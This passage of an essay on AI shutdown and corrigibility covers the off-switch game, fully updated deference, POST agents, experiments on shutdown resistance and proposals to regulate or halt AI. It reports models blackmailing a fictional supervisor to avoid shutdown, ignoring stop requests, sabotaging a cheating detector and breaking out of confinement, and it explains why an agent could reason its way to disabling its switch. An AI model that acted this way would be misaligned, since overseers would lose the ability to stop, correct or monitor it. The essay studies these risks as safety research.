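Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human prevents the bad outcome.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. She allows the good action with probability 0.8 and the bad one with probability 0.2, so waiting is worth

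0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

The robot should still wait. But if it becomes certain that *U* is +10, waiting for the same human is worth only 8, while acting is worth 10, so it has a reason to disable the switch. With these numbers, waiting is the best choice only while the robot's confidence that the action is good is between one third and eight ninths. Below one third, the robot should switch itself off, and above eight ninths, it should act without asking.

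Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who errs 20% of the time when 10 points are at stake would err about 6% of the time when 20 are. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues later worked out what the robot should do given any beliefs it might hold and any pattern of human error.

It is sometimes acceptable for a robot to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't have an off switch. The danger is that a robot wrongly treats a competent operator like a toddler. Designers can reduce this danger by making the robot less certain of its own judgment, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

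### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only way to learn about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained AI safety topics, turns this possibility into an objection to the whole approach.

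With the numbers above, suppose the robot can disable its switch, study people until it knows *U*, and then act only if *U* is +10. This plan is worth 6, against 3.2 for waiting for a human who errs 20% of the time. Even if studying people reduces the plan's value by one point, it is still better than waiting for the human's decision. The robot can calculate this in advance, so it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain about *U*.

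So far the human benefits too, because she also gets 6 instead of 3.2. But this can change if the robot's way of learning is faulty. Suppose it studies all the evidence and concludes that *U* is +10, when it is really −20. It will then see her attempt to switch it off as a mistake and ignore the button. The programmers wanted the button partly in case they had made errors like this in designing the robot.

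The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Until it learns the colour, it seems to have a reason to let people shut it down and pursue their own plans, which will probably involve a lot of that colour. But it can just ask them, and once they answer "red", it has no further use for their opinions and loses that reason to accept being shut down.

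Russell replied that an AI would become certain of something so absurd only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. If they gave some probability to every reasonable account of what people want, evidence would gradually lead the AI towards the right one. If it ended up with a goal only 0.1% different from the right one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. He also argued that gathering more information is itself an action, so the AI should ask permission first unless it is sure that this is harmless.

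Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on its best guess. He thought any learning rule people now know how to write would leave that guess very far from what they really value.

The two men disagree mainly about whether an AI could form a badly wrong idea of what humans want that no evidence would correct. Russell's robot is safe if that can't happen. Otherwise, uncertainty makes the robot cautious for a while but doesn't guarantee that the switch will keep working. The inequality above is still correct, but it applies only to a robot that can't get better information by bypassing the human. Developers who rely on uncertainty therefore have to verify the robot's learning rule before switching the robot on, which is much the same task as verifying its goals.

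### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for a safeguard that would work even if the AI's goals are wrong. Two theorems suggest that an agent that can rank every pair of outcomes will rarely be neutral about shutdown. If it is neutral, like the AI in the table of rewards, any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that don't rank every pair.

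POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is roughly the agent's life from start to shutdown. A POST agent that likes paperclips prefers making 100 to making 10 if it runs for the same time either way. But it has no preference between a short run that yields 10 and a long run that yields a million, which Thornley takes to mean that it chooses between them at random.

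Having no preference between two options is different from finding them equally good. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they found pistachio and plain mint equally good, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

Thornley shows that, with some further conditions, such an agent pursues its goal while ignoring the probability of each length of run. Suppose it can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on blocking the stop button:

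| | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if not | Chance of an early stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| Block the button | 9 | 99 | 5% |

An ordinary maximiser's expected total is 55 paperclips if it leaves the button alone and 94.5 if it blocks it, so it blocks the button. The POST agent does not use the last column. Blocking would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether or not someone stops it early, so it leaves the button alone, even if nobody has given it a good goal.

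To train an agent to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, developers reward it less if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, and don't let it see or remember its earlier choices. It then learns to choose the length at random. Thornley and colleagues report that this works in simple agents. Omohundro might object that an agent with gaps in its preferences could lose out in a series of trades, and would therefore fill the gaps. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid those losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

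Thorstad objects to how much a POST agent gives up. In small computer games that Carissa Cullen and colleagues used to test the method, an agent collects coins and can press a button to postpone the end of the game. An ordinary agent presses the button whenever doing so earns it more coins. A POST agent still chooses the length of the game at random, even if a longer game offers a thousand times as many coins. This is a real drawback, but Thornley wants to avoid agents that prolong their own lives whenever they see an advantage, and people can always decide to let a POST agent run for longer.

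A greater limitation is that POST deals only with shutdown. Thornley leaves aside the other parts of corrigibility, such as accepting changes, repairing safety measures and passing corrigibility on to successors. A seed AI that lets people switch it off offers little protection if it has already written a successor that doesn't.

The approaches may also be compatible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a stop instruction as another human preference that an uncertain robot tries to satisfy. It requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of all other preferences.

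### How current models respond

Today's AI models are not explicit maximisers like these theoretical agents, so researchers have to test whether they allow themselves to be stopped. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Claude 4 model had blackmailed a fictional supervisor who was planning to shut it down. Thorstad pays more attention to a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems, then warned them partway through that continuing would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

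The models may have resisted shutdown to preserve themselves, or because they had two conflicting instructions and misjudged which took priority. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Telling the models that a more capable system would replace them also eliminated it, although this should have increased resistance if they were trying to preserve themselves. This favours the second explanation for those models, though Grok 4's results show that some needed a lot of clarification.

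However, Russell's coffee argument doesn't depend on the robot wanting to survive. A model that keeps going because it hasn't finished its task is behaving like his robot, except that it usually stops if someone explains that stopping takes priority over the task.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven recent models on a much wider range of work. They inserted requests to stop into recorded programming tasks and gave the models a way to check that each request came from the operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers also ran smaller experiments in which the models had no way to check. In some of these, they hid a fake request in the data the model was working with, so that stopping was the mistake. These are the results for the set of tasks with the highest overall rate:

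| | Didn't stop, could check | Didn't stop, couldn't check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance to being stopped may come from a model's inability to verify who is asking. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the stop requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could, and fake requests rarely stopped it. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request, but a stranger could have stopped it almost as easily as its operator could. An operator needs a model that can distinguish them from a stranger, so a way to prove who is asking is a useful part of any stop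 button.

On a set of tasks from real programmers' work, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so suspicion doesn't explain them all. The reasons models gave were often that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was running out, it decided to work faster. The stated reasons may not be the actual causes, and in about half of the failures on another set of tasks the models gave none. On the two standard sets of test tasks, most models that didn't stop kept working without openly refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

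Even a low failure rate matters if there are many copies of a model. If each copy independently has a 0.3% chance of not stopping, the chance that all of 1,000 copies stop is only about 5%. The tests measure whether a model complies when told to stop. For now, operators can usually cut off copies that don't comply, because they control the computers the copies run on.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how much the conversations seemed like tests. The standard programming tasks were easy to identify as tests, but the sessions from real programmers' work seemed no more like tests than ordinary use did. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes failed to stop in those sessions too, so an artificial setting alone doesn't explain their failures. The researchers saw no failures from the other four models in those sessions.

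A model that accepts shutdown may still resist monitoring. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks sometimes sabotaged a program for detecting such cheating. This could be an attempt to avoid detection, or part of a general habit of bad behaviour learned along with the cheating. Either way, an operator who relied on the program might never learn of a reason to press the stop button. Biyani and colleagues' test wouldn't reveal this problem, because it begins only after the operator asks the model to stop. They point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score.

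## Who was to enforce the condition

A model that stops whenever its operator asks gives little protection if the operator never asks. The same is true of a check before the system starts. Somebody has to decide that the system isn't ready and enforce that decision, even if a company has spent billions building it or a rival is close behind. Developers might do this themselves, or governments might force them to. Some people wanted everyone to agree not to build such systems at all, and others wanted a machine to make and enforce the decision.

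### Leaving it to the developers

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky opposed both regulation and bans. He expected the brightest researchers to run the most advanced projects and to be the most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI. He thought a committee, or Congress, would enforce whatever guidelines its members found most plausible. The compulsory features people had suggested to him were always "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

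He thought such rules would do harm. External reference semantics leaves an AI's goals open, which lets the AI accept correction. Regulators who wanted to restrict the AI would see the open goals as a loophole, and closing it would remove that ability.

Yudkowsky conceded that a review board whose members understood less than the average researcher could still be useful if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. But the board would also impose its ideas on all the better projects, and he expected this to cause more trouble than the board prevented. This objection weakens as the number of leading projects grows, because a larger group is more likely to include an incompetent project.

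Yudkowsky's best argument was that nobody could check whether a project met some of the requirements. An inspector can easily check whether a replicator's designers have encrypted its blueprint, as the Foresight Guidelines recommend. With more effort, an inspector could check whether an AI uses external reference semantics. But nobody could inspect a project for unity of will, or confirm that its programmers weren't fooling themselves. Yudkowsky compared this to a law requiring modular code, meaning code in well-separated parts. Programmers who don't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could apply objectively and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI.

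A law that halved the risk from AI would be well worth having even if it didn't guarantee safety, just as building codes are worth having even though some buildings still collapse. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against a law that certifies an AI as Friendly, but much weaker against one that forbids very large projects, because an inspector could enforce that without understanding anybody's goals.

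He preferred "selective support", which means choosing a technology one likes and trying to speed up its development. This doesn't require a majority, and even the first supporter helps. He also wanted researchers to put informal pressure on one another.

### Ten rivals or a hundred

Leaving safety to developers works only if careful developers aren't much slower than others. Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the AI. Differences in talent and funding would probably matter more than the effort a project saved by ignoring Friendliness.

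But he thought this would change as computers improved. More computing power makes it easier to build an AI, but doesn't obviously make it easier to build a Friendly one, which depends on understanding. With enough computing power, a team could breed an AI by directed evolution, producing many programs and keeping the best, without understanding how the result works. Making that AI Friendly would then take most of the effort, so a project that "cheated" by skipping that work would finish first. He wrote that humanity might then survive if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred.

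He gave no calculation, but it is easy to see why the number matters. Suppose each project independently has a 95% chance of taking Friendliness seriously. The chance that all of them do is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% for ten projects

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% for a hundred

For a hundred projects to be as safe as ten, each would need a 99.5% chance.

More rivals also leave less time for a pause. Yudkowsky wanted a controlled ascent to be short compared with the usual differences in speed between projects, and shorter still if the leader was only slightly ahead. Suppose *n* projects will each succeed at a random time in the next ten years. The average gap between the first and the second is 10/(*n* + 1) years. With ten projects, this is about 11 months, so the leader could perhaps spend two or three months checking and still be first. With a hundred projects, the gap is only about 36 days.

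Modern AI is closer to the case that worried him. Companies use enormous computing power to produce systems they only partly understand, though they don't breed them by directed evolution. His argument about rivals therefore undermines his case for relying on developers, since careful teams can't protect anyone from a careless one. He might have answered that a ban would make the careless team more likely to win. If governments outlawed AI research, he expected the most advanced project to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about Friendliness.

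### Hibbard's case for public regulation

In May 2003 Hibbard called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. He accepted that individual researchers would have the important ideas, but expected wealthy organisations to acquire them by reading the published work, hiring the researchers or buying the results. Governments might seize them. The most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers", and the owners would choose the AIs' goals. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. Hibbard therefore wanted a public movement strong enough to create an agency that would monitor AI development and enforce rules, as governments already did for cars and household chemicals.

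Yudkowsky (2003) answered for SIAI the next day in the email thread *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. An organisation that tried to build an AI to maximise its profits wouldn't get what it wanted, because it wouldn't understand enough to control the result. People who fought over the AI's values were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He thought anybody who knew how to give an AI values could easily find a fair way to choose them. He also saw no chance of forcing Friendliness on a developer who opposed it, since he would be astonished if even willing developers understood the method.

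Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was imagining a different kind of AI and attributed six assumptions to him, including that an AI's power depends on its computing resources, that everyone has roughly the same methods, that AIs arrive gradually with no decisive first one, and that officials can tell from a design whether it is safe. Yudkowsky rejected all six. He was willing to leave a program to ordinary politics if it couldn't rapidly improve itself.

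Hibbard replied that he had never said safe AI would be easy, and that officials already regulate nuclear power, which isn't simple either. The comparison supports his case less than he thought, because nuclear engineers know what makes a reactor dangerous and can measure it.

Hibbard was right about who would be in charge. Companies now spend more than $5 billion on a single data centre, and they decide what their models are for. The leading companies also use similar methods, and AI has come into use gradually. But Yudkowsky was right that officials wouldn't be able to inspect an AI and tell whether its goals were safe, and its makers can't reliably do that either.

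### One enforceable rule

Later that month, Yudkowsky asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of regulation had met this challenge so far.

On 29 May, Hibbard proposed requiring any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* operations per second to start with human happiness, judged from outward signs, as its only value. He guessed that *N* might be about 10¹⁵ and allowed exemptions for harmless uses.

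In the strict version of his enforcement plan, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build such machines. In the looser version, private projects could get a licence, but inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the design complied. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, or manufacturers would sell them only to certified data centres. Treaties would create an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

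Yudkowsky objected that a drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins could satisfy the happiness rule, an objection much like his example of the smiley faces. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn what really makes people happy, just as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. But knowing what makes people happy wouldn't make the machine pursue it. If Congress had passed this rule, it might have required a fatal design, which is what Yudkowsky had expected Congress to do.

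The enforcement plan is much better than the rule. It doesn't depend on anybody's theory of happiness, and Hibbard had noticed that there are far fewer chip factories than chips. But such a law can quickly go out of date. He expected single chips to level off at around 10¹² operations per second. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ of the simple operations that AI models need each second, so one chip would have reached the limit in his proposed law.

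Hibbard also considered projects that ignore the law. They would have to hide their computers, staff and network use, while projects that cooperated could draw on the government's huge resources. He called countries without regulation a "disturbing problem" and could only hope that democracies would work together or build a safe AI first. The second hope depends on winning another race, this time between countries.

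### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had already proposed a more drastic answer in an essay for Wired (2000). He worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He thought defences such as an artificial immune system would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies or pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

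Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international convention in 1972. The United States had concluded that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so developing them would mostly arm its enemies. He admitted that the new technologies would be harder to give up. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, and governments could keep military research in national laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit. Inspectors would need to examine businesses on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would have to report violations even if they suffered greatly for it.

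The example is less encouraging than he made it sound. The convention has no inspectors, and after joining it the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for about twenty years. The United States could tolerate some cheating because it had other weapons and didn't need biological ones. A country that gives up advanced AI gives up much more, including money and medical research.

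Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we" because he thought humanity was far too divided to make such a choice together. People united enough to give up AI would find it much easier to end world hunger. As a test case, he suggested giving up nuclear weapons everywhere, since they have few civilian uses. Meanwhile, growing computing power would bring AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then smaller groups, and finally a lone hacker in a basement.

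The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also rejected Joy's proposal. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) considered these developments inevitable and wanted ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Ben Goertzel (2011) later made the objection more concrete in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, predicting that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an excellent opportunity rather than an example to follow.

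Yudkowsky also warned against choosing a policy because it offers some hope of avoiding all risk. In his example, people can accept a 20% risk of extinction or try something with a 5% chance of removing the risk and a 95% chance of raising it to 90%. The second choice feels better to some people, but its total risk is 0.95 × 90%, or about 86%.

With these numbers, relinquishment would need at least a 78% chance of success to be the better choice. But the numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the 20% chance that careful development ends in extinction. If that chance were 80%, relinquishment would be worth trying with only an 11% chance of success.

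### Giving the job to a machine

In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked how SIAI's design would ever become the standard without government, and whether the institute intended to build the first AI and take over the world before governments could react.

*Creating Friendly AI* contains a partial answer. Yudkowsky thought the first superintelligent Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system that would let people do what they liked except attack or enslave others. He preferred this to a world of many independent AIs because one of them would eventually be an aggressor. He insisted that the AI, not its programmers, would decide whether a Sysop was a good idea. A working Sysop could enforce almost any rule, but nobody would be enforcing anything until it existed, and by then the first team would already have succeeded or failed.

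Goertzel proposed a more modest machine in 2011. He thought nobody had any idea how to build Yudkowsky's kind of AI, and he doubted that governments could keep up with technology as it put more destructive power into fewer hands. His "AI Nanny" would be as far above humans as humans are above apes, but no further. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a large force of robots. Its goals would include

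- not changing its goals, and not rapidly changing its own intelligence
- preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them
- listening to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals
- handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

People would use the time to work out what should come next. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, his later journal article on the idea, also considers a version that would block superintelligence forever.

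The entry *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at SIAI, argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel found it implausible that a Nanny could be as hard to build as Friendly AI, because it wouldn't have to keep its goals through radical changes to itself. He has a point, since people would only need to verify one fairly stable system. But they would still have to choose the right goals for a machine with power over everybody, and the list shows how easily they could go wrong, since a stop button is a technology that threatens the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals.

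Goertzel dismissed Omohundro's argument about AI drives because he thought it applied mainly to AIs with rivals of similar strength. But the chess robot in that argument would resist being switched off even without rivals.

He admitted that somebody would have to install the Nanny, either by seizing power or through much closer cooperation between governments than exists today. Governments that could agree to install it could probably also agree to the less drastic step of banning uncontrolled self-improvement.

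### How MIRI came to want a halt

Yudkowsky eventually adopted a position close to Joy's. By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that its main line of research since 2017 had largely failed. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip, to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI and lower that cap over time, and to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike.

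MIRI now works mainly on persuading governments. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told Canadian members of parliament that the world needs an "off-switch" for AI development. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he meant the technical, legal and institutional means for governments to agree on strict limits, verify them and enforce them if they ever decide to, not a shutdown of all AI. MIRI has also drafted a model treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That is about 16 times Hibbard's guess of 10¹⁵.

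His change of mind is consistent with the arithmetic of 2001. Yudkowsky now thinks that an AI built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so he prefers even a small chance of a successful halt to continuing. People who estimate the risk at 5% can accept the same arithmetic and still oppose a halt.

His objection that nobody can write a law to guarantee Friendliness still holds, and it has become a reason to prefer a halt. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without knowing an AI's goals, so a limit on computing power resembles the Foresight rules he thought were easy to check.

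The lone hacker is less of a worry for now, because training a leading model takes many expensive chips that come from very few factories. But Yudkowsky was right that the resources needed would keep falling. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. After five years, a developer who stayed within a fixed limit could do what had once taken 243 times that much computing power. A halt would therefore need either a limit that falls over time, as Yudkowsky proposed, or a fixed limit combined with controls on research.

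His objection to the word "we" is still the most serious one. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects reasons to think China might agree to limits. In November 2024 Xi Jinping publicly agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. TC260, China's main standards body for AI, has described a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that includes recursive self-improvement, and has asked whether people will be able to control it. These statements show that Chinese officials take the problem seriously, but making them is much easier for a government than letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

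### What people have proposed since 2024

Chinese and Western scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) wrote the closest modern equivalent of the original condition in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out, in its first red line, any AI that can copy or improve itself unless people have explicitly approved this and helped with it. This covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". The scientists wanted governments to register large training runs and to keep countries without adequate rules out of world markets. Developers would have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems won't cross the line.

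The statement has no legal force. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm. The statement's wording also leaves a large gap, because it doesn't require anyone to know a new system's goals. If an AI designs its successor and a tired engineer approves the training run, a human has approved and perhaps assisted. The validation switch in controlled ascent had the same weakness.

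In October 2025, the signatories of a much shorter statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, gives the text in *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The requirement for public support addresses Hibbard's complaint that SIAI ignored ordinary people. But the statement doesn't define superintelligence or name anyone to decide when scientists have reached a consensus.

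In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have tried to turn the idea into law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Sanders announced the plan in early September, he referred to a recent incident involving OpenAI. During a safety exercise, more than 1,000 of its agents had broken out of their confinement and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they looked for answers to their assignment.

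The two men introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Developers would submit their plans to the department before starting work and need its approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would closely resemble the agency Hibbard wanted in 2003.

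The bill has not become law. Roll Call reports that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. This is essentially Yudkowsky's old objection. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on one.

The section on self-improvement has a different problem. The sponsors would ban any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a hostile but careful article, points out that the sponsors have said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By their own account, then, the bill would outlaw existing models. It would forbid companies even to possess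 them, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations. That might be what the sponsors want, but it goes much further than a ban on superintelligence.

In early November 2026, Casar called for something narrower when he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). The day before, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Casar then said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. But Reason notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

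Writing that definition will be difficult. If the law covers every program that helps improve itself, it covers an optimising compiler that compiles its own source code. If it covers only AIs that improve themselves without human involvement, a company can avoid it by having somebody approve each step. A useful law would probably have to limit how much AI can speed up AI research before outsiders have checked the result, and regulators would need a reliable way to measure the speedup.

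Representative Brad Sherman of California has proposed a smaller step, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. It would fund a federal programme to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication, self-preservation and goals of their own, and to prevent these traits. In 2003, members of Yudkowsky's mailing list were already discussing testimony before Sherman's committee.
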